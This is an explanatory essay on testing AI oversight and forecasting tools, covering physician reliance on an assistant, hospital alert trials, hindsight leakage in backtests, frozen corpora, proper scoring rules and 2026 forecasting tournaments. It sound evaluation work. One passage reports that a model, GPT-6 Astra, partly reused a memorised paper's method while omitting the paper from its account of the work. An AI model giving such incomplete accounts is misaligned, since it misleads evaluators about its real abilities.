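An accurate tool can improve people's decisions and still leave those decisions worse than the tool's own. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, an AI assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites its sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with its citations and could revise their own.

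| Who decides | Correct answers out of 736 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians with CORA | 608 | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| Ideal physicians, who follow CORA only when it is right | 692 | 94.0% |

The last two rows follow from the published counts. CORA corrected many errors, but the physicians would have done better on these questions by accepting every answer it gave, and better still by telling its good advice from its bad. They switched to CORA's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

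Citations made the physicians more willing to follow both good and bad advice. When CORA was wrong but a citation seemed to support it, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. When no citation seemed to support it, they did so in 2 of 25. The citations were not assigned at random, so the 23 cases may have involved harder questions. Even so, a buyer should not assume that an oversight tool is safe just because it shows its sources.

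This study was not randomised, and every physician saw CORA's answer, so part of the improvement could have come from taking a second look. A trial that gives only some physicians the AI avoids this problem, but it needs enough participants to detect the benefit. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports a randomised trial with practising physicians whose sample-size calculation called for 35 people per group to detect a difference of 16 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 4 points would take 16 times as many, about 560 per group, so a small trial can miss a worthwhile benefit.

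#### Trials of hospital alerts

Alerts that a hospital patient is getting worse are closer to oversight, because staff have to notice the alert, believe it and act on it. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 randomised trials of such systems. Six of the trials, with 13,716 observations, were similar enough to compare deaths.

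| System, compared with usual care | Odds ratio for death | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts from fixed rules | 0.91 | 0.35 to 2.30 |
| Alerts from predictive models | 1.22 | 0.61 to 2.31 |
| Continuous monitoring of vital signs | 0.70 | 0.36 to 1.29 |

A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths. All three intervals include 1, and the one for predictive models is consistent with anything from a large reduction in deaths to more than twice the odds of dying. Yin and colleagues had very low confidence in every comparison. The trials therefore show that hospitals adopted predictive alerts without good evidence that they save lives, though the alerts may still be useful.

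Yin and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on how the alert appears and who has to respond, as well as on the algorithm. Two hospitals could install the same model and get different results because only one has a team free to go to the bedside. Evidence from other fields is also mixed. Amin and colleagues cite gains from AI assistance in medical imaging and call centres, but also a study in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances.

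A trial can also miss the harm that develops slowly when reviewers stop looking for problems themselves. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring how well people perform without the AI after using it for some time. For an oversight tool, that would show how reviewers would perform when the tool is down or meets a kind of failure it cannot detect. Roni Numa, a retired general who led a review of how the army handled Jericho Wall, blamed reliance on technology for the intelligence failure of 7 October, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026).

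### Why heeded warnings look false

If people act on a correct warning and prevent the disaster, the records contain an alert and no disaster, just as they would after a false alarm. The tool therefore looks worse the more effectively people respond to its warnings.

In the example of the agency with 10,000 projects a year, the tool flags 9 of the 10 projects heading for disaster, along with about 500 sound ones.

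| Disasters averted because of an alert | Disasters that still happen | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 of 10, or 90% | 9 of 509, or 1.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 of 4, or 75% | 3 of 509, or 0.6% |
| 9 | 1 | 0 of 1, or 0% | 0 of 509, or 0% |

In the last row, the tool has prevented nine disasters, but an auditor who compares alerts with outcomes would conclude that it has never been right. A developer who retrained the tool on these records would teach it that the signs of a coming disaster are harmless. Sometimes an investigation finds a cracked part or a forged invoice, which proves that the alert was correct. But if managers respond by postponing a launch or adding guards, there may be no such evidence.

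Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim's observation that a correct prediction of war can make itself false, because the attacker may call off the war once surprise is lost. Israel's command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did that October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. No attack came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility. According to Betts, Elazar could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right.

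Something similar may have happened in 2023. Some reports say that Hamas planned to attack that spring but cancelled after noticing changes in the Israeli deployment, and that the army treated the episode as a false alarm. Ynet also reports that Hamas came close to carrying out the plan around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023, but says that Israeli intelligence did not realise it at the time. If so, any change in deployment may have been a lucky precaution instead of a response to a correct warning, and the absence of an attack that spring is not enough to show which it was.

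People who dismiss every warning can be right most of the time. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every prediction of war, and said, "I was only wrong twice." His two errors were the world wars, but at one prediction a year he would have been right about 96% of the time.

### Random assignment of access

Random assignment solves the problem because nobody has to decide whether a particular alert was correct. The agency could run the tool on every project but show its alerts only to a randomly chosen half of its review teams. Except for chance differences, the two halves would differ only in whether they see the alerts. If the tool works, the half that sees them should have fewer disasters, even if no one can tell which disasters were avoided.

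Because no one acts on the hidden alerts, the agency can use them to measure how often the tool is right when its warnings don't change the outcome. It can then measure the effect of the tool's advice by comparing the two halves.

Assigning the tool to whole teams is usually better than assigning it to individual projects. A reviewer who sees alerts on some projects may start looking for the same problems in the others, which would make the tool's effect look smaller. If the agency intends to give every team the tool, it can draw lots for the order in which they receive it. Yin and colleagues' review includes some of these stepped-wedge trials. The analysis has to allow for other changes over time, because most observations without the tool come earlier than those with it.

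The main obstacle to a trial is that disasters are rare. Without the tool, each half of the agency's projects would have about five a year. If two in three correct alerts averted a disaster, the half with access would have two. The agency would need about six years of results for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only one correct alert in four averted a disaster, it would need about 55 years. Several agencies could pool their results, or the trial could measure a more common outcome, such as whether reviewers order an inspection or catch a planted fault. More inspections are a benefit only if they find problems, so the trial should also count the problems found.

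A trial is easiest to justify when people don't know whether the tool helps and the teams without it keep all their usual safeguards. Hiding a specific warning of an imminent attack is much harder to justify. The organisers can let an independent monitor see the hidden alerts and release the most serious ones under a rule written in advance. Each release makes the two groups more alike, so the trial will tend to understate the tool's effect.

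A national leadership or a single launch board cannot be split into two comparable groups, but an agency can randomise parts of the process below that level. For example, it could choose half of its analysts' formal dissents at random and send them to a commander two levels higher as well as to the analysts' immediate superiors, while the other half went only to the immediate superiors, as usual. If the dissents sent higher led to more changes of plan, and later checks showed those changes were justified, that would be direct evidence against Betts's pessimism.

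## Reconstructed cases with the outcome hidden

A randomised trial of an oversight tool can take decades when disasters are rare. Testing the tool on past decisions can give results within days, but the tester has to rebuild those decisions from the information people had at the time, include some that turned out well, and hide the outcomes from both the tool and the graders. A past decision rebuilt this way is called a reconstructed case.

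### The design, applied to company audits

Suppose that in December 2026 an audit regulator wants to know whether a tool can pick out company accounts that will later need correcting. (The figures here are invented.) The regulator first selects cases by a rule that ignores how they turned out, such as taking every company on one stock exchange whose auditor signed its annual accounts in March 2026. This gives 2,000 companies. The tool then answers the same question about each one: will the company correct these accounts by the end of November? Because no company was chosen for being interesting, the request gives the tool no hint about the outcome.

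*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) uses a similar rule to write forecasting questions about past dates. For official statistics, a template sets the threshold from figures that were already public. One question is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. Someone who wrote the question after seeing the answer might have picked a number that hinted at it.

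By the end of November, 40 of the 2,000 companies have corrected their accounts. The regulator takes all 40 and a random 200 of the other 1,960. It could also add companies whose auditors raised a serious objection that led to no correction, since these are the hardest to tell from the failures. It should report the results for these companies separately, because a tool will probably raise more false alarms about them than about ordinary companies.

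Next, the regulator collects only what each auditor could have read on the day of signing. Documents saved at the time are the safest. Wang and colleagues use about 20 million news pages a web crawler captured before the forecast date, along with the last version of each relevant Wikipedia article from before that date. They also let the tool search the live web, where a language model checks whether each page was public before the forecast date.

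That model is given neither the question nor its answer. Wang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier system, Agentic Time Machine, whose filter was given the answers. That filter withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome. Removing correct predictions makes the test harder than the real task, so whoever screens the files should not know the outcomes either.

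The regulator keeps the outcomes in a separate file that neither the tool nor the graders can open. It needs to remove company names from the tool's files only if the training data for the tool's model might include the outcomes. Otherwise the names can stay, because masking them removes evidence. The graders should never see the names, because they may remember which companies got into trouble.

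Evaluators also have to decide the form of the answer in advance. For each company, the tool gives a probability, a yes-or-no flag and at most three concerns in order of importance. Software can score the probability and the flag. Accountants who don't know the outcomes read the concerns and record whether they would have extended the audit.

Checking whether the tool found the right fault is harder, because the checkers have to know what the fault was. The regulator can give them five unlabelled lists of the tool's concerns, one about the failed company and four about other companies, and ask which lists describe the fault. If, across many cases, the checkers find the fault in 60% of the lists about failed companies and 50% of the others, the tool is mostly raising concerns that would fit any company.

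Finally, the regulator reports both kinds of error.

| Companies in the test | Flagged | Not flagged | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 that corrected their accounts | 28 | 12 | 30% missed | 18% to 45% |
| 200 that did not | 20 | 180 | 10% false alarms | 7% to 15% |

Each sound company in the sample represents 9.8 on the exchange, so the tool would have flagged about 196 of the 1,960 sound companies there. Its precision across the whole exchange would therefore have been 28 / (28 + 196), or 12.5%, compared with 28 / 48, or 58%, among the 240 companies in the test.

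### Events after the model's cutoff

Telling a model to forget an outcome does not work reliably, so the cleanest solution is to test it on events that happened after its training data ended. The tool still needs documents to search, and date filters on live search engines let later information through, so the tester has to use a frozen corpus.

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of this kind, Bench to the Future 2. It has 1,417 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as court cases, regulation and diplomacy, asked in October 2025 and settled by the end of that year. Each question comes with about 10,100 saved web pages on average. According to *Backtesting with LLMs*, by FutureSearch, the company behind the test, research agents gather everything they can find on a question before the outcome is known, so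 they cannot favour the pages that later prove important.

Liptay and colleagues report that the test can detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score. That probably holds only for forecasters who give very similar answers, since most of the paper's comparisons have margins of error between 0.005 and 0.011. The test can still tell the leading models apart. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.131 and one running Grok 4.20 scored 0.165, a difference of about 0.03 with a margin of error of 0.011. With ten questions instead of more than a thousand, the margin would have been above 0.12, too large to distinguish the two.

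The ranking depends on whether the models have to find the evidence themselves. Opus 4.6 led when each model did its own searching. When all the models worked from the same prepared research summaries, its score worsened to 0.153 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 0.141. A buyer who tests audit tools on finished files may therefore choose the wrong one for a job that is largely searching.

#### Judging the reasoning as well as the answer

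A forecaster can reason well and still give a low probability to something that then happens. Liptay and colleagues wanted to find errors in Opus 4.6's reasoning without using hindsight to count every miss as an error. They selected the roughly 5% of questions on which Opus scored worst, plus the roughly 5% on which it did worst compared with their own stronger forecasting system, which didn't know the outcomes either. Expert human forecasters reviewed the resulting 130 questions and found significant reasoning errors in 24. An error counted only if it appeared in two separate runs.

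One of the 24 concerned a recycling bill that Brazil's lower house had repeatedly scheduled but never voted on. Opus gave it a 30% chance of passing by the end of 2025. The house passed it on 29 October, 12 days before Brazil hosted the COP30 climate summit. In its first run, Opus made 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure, and none about the summit. The stronger system, also without hindsight, gave the bill 70% and cited the summit as a powerful reason for the government to act, so it was possible to recognize the summit's importance beforehand.

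This comparison is a safeguard, but the outcome still influenced which questions the experts saw. If the bill had failed, the stronger system's 70% would have been the worse forecast, and the question would not have counted as one where Opus fell behind. An audit regulator could avoid this by choosing the companies on which two tools disagree most, whatever happened to them, and showing accountants both arguments without the outcome. That would also reveal cases where a tool was right for a bad reason, which the review of Opus's worst forecasts could not find.

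#### Hindcast and the choice of questions

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen et al., 2026) replays questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, using a frozen archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments. Each question has its own cutoff date, and searches return nothing posted after that date. The betting price at the cutoff shows what informed people thought at the time, so it serves as a baseline for the models to beat. For an audit tool, the equivalent would be the risk rating that the auditor recorded when signing the accounts.

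Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine fairly small models tested. The best model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 0.234 to 0.179. With the archive, the number of models that did better than answering 50% to every question rose from three to six.

But Ye and colleagues chose the questions in a way that probably exaggerates the benefit. A language model with access to each outcome searched the archive for evidence, and they kept only questions for which it rated the evidence strong. Its rating rose with posts that supported the true outcome and fell with posts that contradicted it, which tends to remove questions on which the archive was misleading. A tester who included only audits with clear warnings in the file would make the same mistake, even if every document was authentic and correctly dated.

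The archive still misled the models on some questions. Many of the entertainment questions asked whether a song would top the charts that week, and the answer was nearly always no. Models without the archive usually predicted no, but models with it found excited fans and treated their excitement as evidence that the song would reach number one. An audit tool that searches investor forums could wrongly treat loud complaints as evidence of fraud, and a test would reveal this error only if it included sound companies.

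#### Seeing when a warning appears

In most of these tests the tool forecasts from a single date, but an overseer also needs to know how early a warning would have come. A flag raised two days before a company announces a correction is accurate but may be useless. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak et al., 2026) releases news to the tool one day at a time. Its archive starts with about 7.1 million articles and gains 244,000 more over 88 simulated days. The tool can't use web search or open any folder dated later than the current simulated day. A regulator could release company filings in the same way and record the day the tool first raised a flag.

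### Hindsight in the tool's own memory

Freezing the corpus, even perfectly, does not freeze the notes that the tool has accumulated. Many tools store earlier searches, users' feedback or summaries of past cases. If the audit regulator freezes the documents at March 2026 but runs the tool with notes gathered up to November, the tool reads the old documents with the benefit of later experience.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, describe a system at a given moment by three things: the documents available (*D*), the model and its search index (*θ*), and the memory built up so far (*M*). All three have to date from before the decision. To measure the effect of the memory, they run the same request twice with everything else held constant, and calculate

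hindsight gain = score with memory from the whole period − score with memory from before the request only

Zhou and colleagues tested a search system that had to find the tables and passages needed to answer a question. The system stored the results of earlier searches and gave extra weight to documents that had come up in similar ones. Its score was the percentage of relevant documents that appeared in the first 100 results. Across 12 combinations of document collection, search method and order of requests, the hindsight gain ranged from 2.62 to 5.24 percentage points. On a separate set of technical questions with real dates, it was 2.72 points.

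The leak also hid a fault. With only legitimate memories, the system did worse in every combination than with no memory at all. Adding later memories hid between 32.7% and 48.4% of this loss. In the combination where they hid the most, legitimate memories lowered performance by about 11 points, but a test that included later memories would have shown a loss of less than 6. Zhou and colleagues also simulated a memory that did help, and later information made it look 4.11 to 9.58 points better than it was.

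These figures come from document search, so they don't predict the size of the effect in an oversight tool that warns of trouble, but the same method can measure it. A regulator could run the audit tool once with its full memory and once with only the notes from before March, then calculate the gain separately for sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. If memory is the only difference between the runs, any consistent gain comes from hindsight. Even if the gain were zero, the full-memory run would not be a valid test, because later notes can help on some cases and hurt on others.

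### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers have removed hindsight by training models only on old text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM from about 54 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) published between 1700 and 1913, most of them in books from Harvard's library. Developers usually teach models to answer questions using example answers from living people or modern models, which would bring modern knowledge back in. Luo and colleagues instead built the example answers almost entirely from words in documents of the period.

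They checked for leaks by asking the model about 1,744 historical events. One version correctly explained and dated about 0.1% of the events after 1913 (roughly one in 1,168). When the date did not have to be right, the figure was 0.6%. Two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, came from periodicals that the library had catalogued under the year of their first volume.

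The low rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the same version could explain and date only 6.2% of the events before 1913, and it presumably had some chance to learn about most of those. If it was equally bad at recalling later events, each one it did recall would imply about 16 in its training data. A larger model, Talkie-1930, recalled 34.5% of the events before its 1930 cutoff and none of the later ones by the strict standard, yet it could name the American president of 1936.

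He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, cover more recent history with ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. They asked each model to complete sentences about presidents and major events. The models answered mostly correctly for years before their cutoffs (76 of 80 for the events) and never correctly for later years. The check used only six elections and six events, all very famous, so it would probably have missed a leak about a particular company.

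Both approaches produce much less capable models. On a set of easy school science questions, TypewriterLM got 43.3% right, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, got 77.4%. An automatic judge rated ChronoGPT-Instruct's answers above those of a similarly sized modern model, which had trained on about 31 times as much text, only 12.6 to 16.8% of the time.

These models are too weak to run an oversight tool, but a tester can use them as a control. He et al. had several models label news headlines as good or bad for a company's shares, then simulated trading on the labels. The strategy's return relative to its risk (the Sharpe ratio) was 0.95 with ChronoGPT-Instruct and 1.53 with the modern model of similar size. At least 62% of the modern model's apparent skill therefore required no knowledge of the future. The other 38% could come from hindsight, greater ability or both, and the comparison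 cannot separate them.

If a model with a training cutoff before the failure gave a warning, that would show the danger was visible in the file to a reader without hindsight. No warning would be much weaker evidence that the danger was hidden, because the model might have been too weak to detect it. The method also requires a model with a suitable cutoff. A 2021 version of ChronoGPT-Instruct could review FTX, and the Ranke-4B models, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, might work for Pearl Harbor. None of the models that Luo or He and their colleagues describe has a cutoff in the years just before Challenger.

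### Disguised cases

A tester who wants to use Challenger with a modern model can try to disguise the case. Business schools have long done this with people. The post *NASA, the Space Shuttle Challenger and Decision-making* (2026) describes an exercise by Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin in which students play John Carter, the founder of a car racing team. Carter's engine has failed in 7 of the last 24 races, and the students have to weigh the risk of another failure against the chance to win a large sponsorship deal in the next race. The seven failures match the number of shuttle flights that had damaged O-rings before Challenger.

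Franklin's *A Challenging Case of Data Analysis* presents the real figures from the Presidential Commission's report in a different, low-stakes setting. Students make a decision from part of the data, reconsider it after receiving more, and learn where the figures came from only at the end. An oversight tool could take the same exercise in two stages. If it reaches the right decision only after the second batch of data, it can recognise the pattern but did not identify what data was missing.

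Disguising a case works well with students who haven't heard of the exercise. A language model's training data probably includes both the disaster and the disguise, since posts on the open web, like the one about Carter's racing team, explain the connection. A new disguise would help for a while, but models often recognise masked cases from the details that remain. The tester could make the case harder to recognise by changing temperature to humidity and the seals to a software component, but then the tool couldn't use its knowledge that rubber stiffens in the cold, which a good reviewer would want to use.

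Evaluators can limit the damage by writing each disguised case in two versions. In the first, engine failures are concentrated in cold weather. In the second, the story and the number of failures are the same, but the failures are unrelated to temperature. The tool reviews each version many times in separate sessions. If it uses the data, it should warn about the cold often in the first version and rarely in the second. Suppose it warns about the cold in 19 of 20 runs of the first version and 17 of 20 runs of the second. Then only 10 percentage points of its 95% warning rate depend on the data, and the rest probably comes from recognising the story.

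After the tool has answered, the tester should also ask it which real event the case resembles, and set the case aside if it names the right one. Disguised cases are therefore more useful for checking whether a tool reasons properly about a pattern than for estimating how many disasters it would catch.

### What the files can still give away

None of these methods solves the problem that failures and successes leave different records. After a company fails, investigators seize its emails and courts publish them. A sound company's emails stay private, and it may delete them after a few years. If the failed companies in a test have 300 documents each and the sound ones have 80, a tool could score well by counting documents.

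A tester can check for this with a simple program that receives only the number and types of documents in each file. If the program ranks failed companies as riskier than sound ones clearly more than half the time, the files reveal the outcome. The usual remedy is to include only documents that every company had to produce by the signing date. But this excludes internal objections and informal messages, which may be where an oversight tool could add something to the auditors' work.

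This difficulty is worse in launch reviews. An engineer who objected to a launch that then went well may have raised the objection in a meeting without minutes, so it is hard to assemble a comparison group of flights that returned safely despite a serious objection from old records alone. In both fields, the most reliable archive is one an organisation builds routinely, by saving a dated copy of the whole file whenever somebody makes a decision.

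Public archives have gaps too. On 89 of 200 especially difficult questions from Bench to the Future 2, Opus 4.6 gave the actual outcome less than a 50% chance in all eight attempts. Liptay and colleagues could not tell whether the saved pages lacked the crucial information, the question was too hard for the agent, or something unlikely had happened. A regulator faces the same uncertainty when an audit tool misses a failing company, and can reduce it by having experienced auditors search the same frozen files without knowing the outcome.

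### How test cases expire

A reconstructed case is useful only until its outcome enters models' training data. Liptay and colleagues published Bench to the Future 2 in April 2026, about four months after its questions were settled. It was already too old to test Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026 and whose forecasts seemed to draw on events after October 2025.

A test by the research group Epoch AI became outdated before its results were published. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to improve one stage of training a language model and checked whether they could match the improvement in a recent research paper. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. By the time Epoch AI finished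 writing up the results, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had appeared, and both showed signs of having memorised the paper.

Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method. It did not mention the paper in its account of the work, but it had searched the starting code for the method's name. Epoch AI found this by inspecting the model's actions. A tester who compared only the scores would have concluded that the newer model was much better at inventing methods. Neither newer model fully matched the paper, so testers can't count on a perfect score to alert them that a case has expired.

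The time an outcome takes to emerge limits which decisions a tester can use. If a model's knowledge ends at date *K*, the test takes place at date *T*, and an outcome takes time *d* to become clear, the tester can use decisions made between *K* and *T* − *d*. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge seems to fade out in June 2026. A test in early December could therefore use about five months of rocket launches, whose outcomes are clear within days. If corrections to company accounts take up to eight months to appear, the test could not use any audits, because the latest audits with known outcomes would date from early April, before the model's knowledge fades out.

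The audit regulator would therefore have to test the tool on an older model. FutureSearch warns that going back a year or more means using a previous generation of models, with a drastic loss of quality. The regulator could shorten the wait for corrections to three months, but companies that corrected their accounts later would then count as sound. It could also require only that the correction, rather than the signing, came after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model would then know some news from after the signing that the auditor did not have.

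Replacing expired cases is easier if the archive doesn't depend on the questions. Bench to the Future 2 needs a new collection of pages for each period, gathered while its questions are still open. Wang and colleagues use a general news archive, so they can generate questions for any past date it covers. Their first set has 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026. They acknowledge that they could see the outcomes when they wrote some of them. Without access to documents, the best of eight recent models did only slightly better on these questions than it would have by answering 50% every time, which suggests that none had learned the outcomes. A new set may be easier or harder than the old one, so a regulator can only tell whether a tool has improved by running its old and new versions on the same fresh cases.

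## Tests recorded before the outcome is known

To test its tool on accounts signed in March 2026, the audit regulator had to check the model's training data, freeze an archive and hide the outcomes from the graders. It could avoid this work with a prospective test, in which it would run the tool on accounts that auditors are signing now, store the answers and wait for the outcomes. Nobody can leak or remember an outcome that has not happened, so it cannot influence the tool, the file or the grader. Paleka and colleagues call prospective testing the gold standard for evaluating a forecaster.

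A prospective test guarantees that the tool did not know the outcome and that its case file contained nothing from after the decision. It also prevents people from reading a warning into the output afterwards, provided that a formula scores a stated probability or readers grade a written warning before the outcome is known. The cases may still differ from those the tool will be used on, because the tester chooses them. A stored forecast also does not show whether people would have acted on it.

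A time-stamped forecast is weak evidence if the tester can discard other forecasts. For four yes-or-no questions, a vendor can file all 16 possible sets of answers and later publish only the correct set. An independent body therefore has to hold the complete list of forecasts and a record of which version of the tool produced each one.

### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

The scoring rule must give forecasters no reason to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster believes that a launch has a probability *q* of failing but reports *p*. The Brier score will be (1 − *p*)² if the launch fails and *p*² if it succeeds, so the forecaster expects a score of

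*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero only if *p* equals *q*, and lower scores are better, so the honest report is best. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

Some reasonable-looking scoring rules lack this property. The table shows the Brier score and the absolute error (the size of the difference between forecast and outcome) that a forecaster who believes the risk is 30% should expect.

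| Reported risk | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 30% (honest) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When forecasts are scored by absolute error, the best strategy is to report zero for every risk below 50%. A developer who tuned an oversight tool on that measure would train it to report moderate risks as zero.

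Calibration, which measures whether events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, has a different flaw. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who is more likely to be chosen. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster is more useful but less well calibrated. The second forecaster does get a better Brier score, but only slightly (0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better).

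### Forecasting tournaments in 2026

Public tournaments apply these methods on a large scale. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a series in which developers enter bots, forecasting programs built on language models, in a new tournament every four months. According to Metaculus, the spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. One question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and another was whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Each question comes with exact criteria for settling it, to prevent later disputes over the answer.

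Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions given to the bots, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It then picked the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so that lucky answers on the shared 99 could not affect the selection, and combined their forecasts into a team forecast.

Wilson (2026) reports the latest results in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December. A score of zero would mean the bot team and the professionals did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

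| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The best bots are now about level with the professionals as a team, though four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer. The typical bot is much weaker, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. So a buyer can't assume a forecasting tool is good just because it uses a recent language model.

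ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081, and projected parity for late 2026. In July 2026, slightly earlier than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

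Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing improving machines with a fixed set of superforecasters' predictions from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus results don't have this weakness, because the professionals answer the same questions in the same season as the machines. Those results also suggest near-parity, which makes that finding much more secure.

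### How a good score can mislead

#### Copying other forecasts

A system can do well in a forecasting tournament by repeating forecasts people have already made. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and entrants see the market's estimate from ten days before their forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score an entrant would get by submitting that estimate unchanged. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard in August 2026, 204 did no better than that score.

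ForecastBench also ran its own simpler models with and without the market's estimate in the prompt. On its scoring index, as Epoch AI explains, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. The models typically scored 51.5 without the estimate and 68.1 with it, so almost all of their apparent skill came from the estimate. They would have scored higher, 70.9, by copying it. These models lacked the search tools of the leading entrants, so the result is weak evidence of how the best systems would do without a market.

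Most oversight decisions have no market, but they often have a human forecast, such as an auditor's risk rating. An audit tool that can read that rating could score well by repeating it. Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring how much a system improves on the human forecast. The regulator could do this by recording the auditor's rating on the day of signing and scoring it alongside the tool's.

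A tester should also compare the tool with a constant forecast. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave models questions from the betting site Polymarket, without documents or prices. On questions settled after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and giving every question the average frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.216. More than half of the models' improvement on 0.25 therefore required no understanding of any question.

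#### Bold bets on a shared cause

Forecasters can also top a leaderboard by gambling. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a series of coins that share the same bias. A hidden fair toss decides whether they all land heads two thirds of the time or one third. An honest forecaster, who doesn't know the direction, gives heads 50% on every coin and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A bold forecaster always gives heads two thirds, for an expected score of 0.22 if the bias favours heads and 0.33 if it favours tails, or 0.28 on average. The bold forecaster is worse on average but has an even chance of beating the honest one. If a rival makes the opposite bet, one of the two bold forecasters will almost certainly win a long contest.

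In a test of audit tools, a recession might affect many of the outcomes at once. A tool that assumed one was coming would raise its estimate for every indebted company, and it would score very well if the recession came. Adding more companies from the same year would not reveal that the tool had just guessed right about the economy. Metaculus chooses its bot team on a separate set of questions, but this doesn't fully prevent the problem, because both sets depend on the same season's events. The best protection is to repeat the test over several periods, with forecasts made from a different starting date each time.

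#### Questions that resolve soon

Tournament organisers need answers within weeks or months, so they favour questions that resolve quickly. Even then, early rankings can mislead. ForecastBench publishes preliminary rankings after about ten days and adds a system to its main leaderboard after 50 days. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. By April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), three of them had fallen below the superforecasters as more questions resolved.

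The need for answers that are quick and easy to obtain also narrows the subject matter. In one ForecastBench question set that Paleka and colleagues examined, half of the 6,402 questions used two templates about whether violent events in a country would increase. In a three-month test, an oversight tool might get its score by predicting missed deadlines, and that score would not measure its ability to spot a crack that takes three years to spread.

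### Models following the start of a war

A tournament question usually stands alone, but an analyst in a crisis has to make sense of a mass of reports that changes every day. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested five models in that situation, using the war that began when Israel and the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The models' training data ended before the war.

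The researchers chose eleven moments between 27 February and 6 March. For each, they gave the models news published before then and asked three to five questions, 42 in all. They asked, for example, whether the United States would strike Iran, whether Britain would join in and whether gas prices would rise. They did not filter the news for relevance or remove duplicates of the same story from different outlets. The pool grew from 158 articles to 1,787, although the oldest dropped out when the text became too long for the models.

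The models were better on economic consequences than on politics. On a scale where 1 is perfect and answering 50% every time gives 0.5, they averaged 0.79 on questions about energy and trade, 0.67 on questions about the war spreading, and 0.67 on questions about political signals and leadership. Li, Li and Zhou suggest that the path from a closed gas plant to higher prices is easier to follow than the intentions of several governments.

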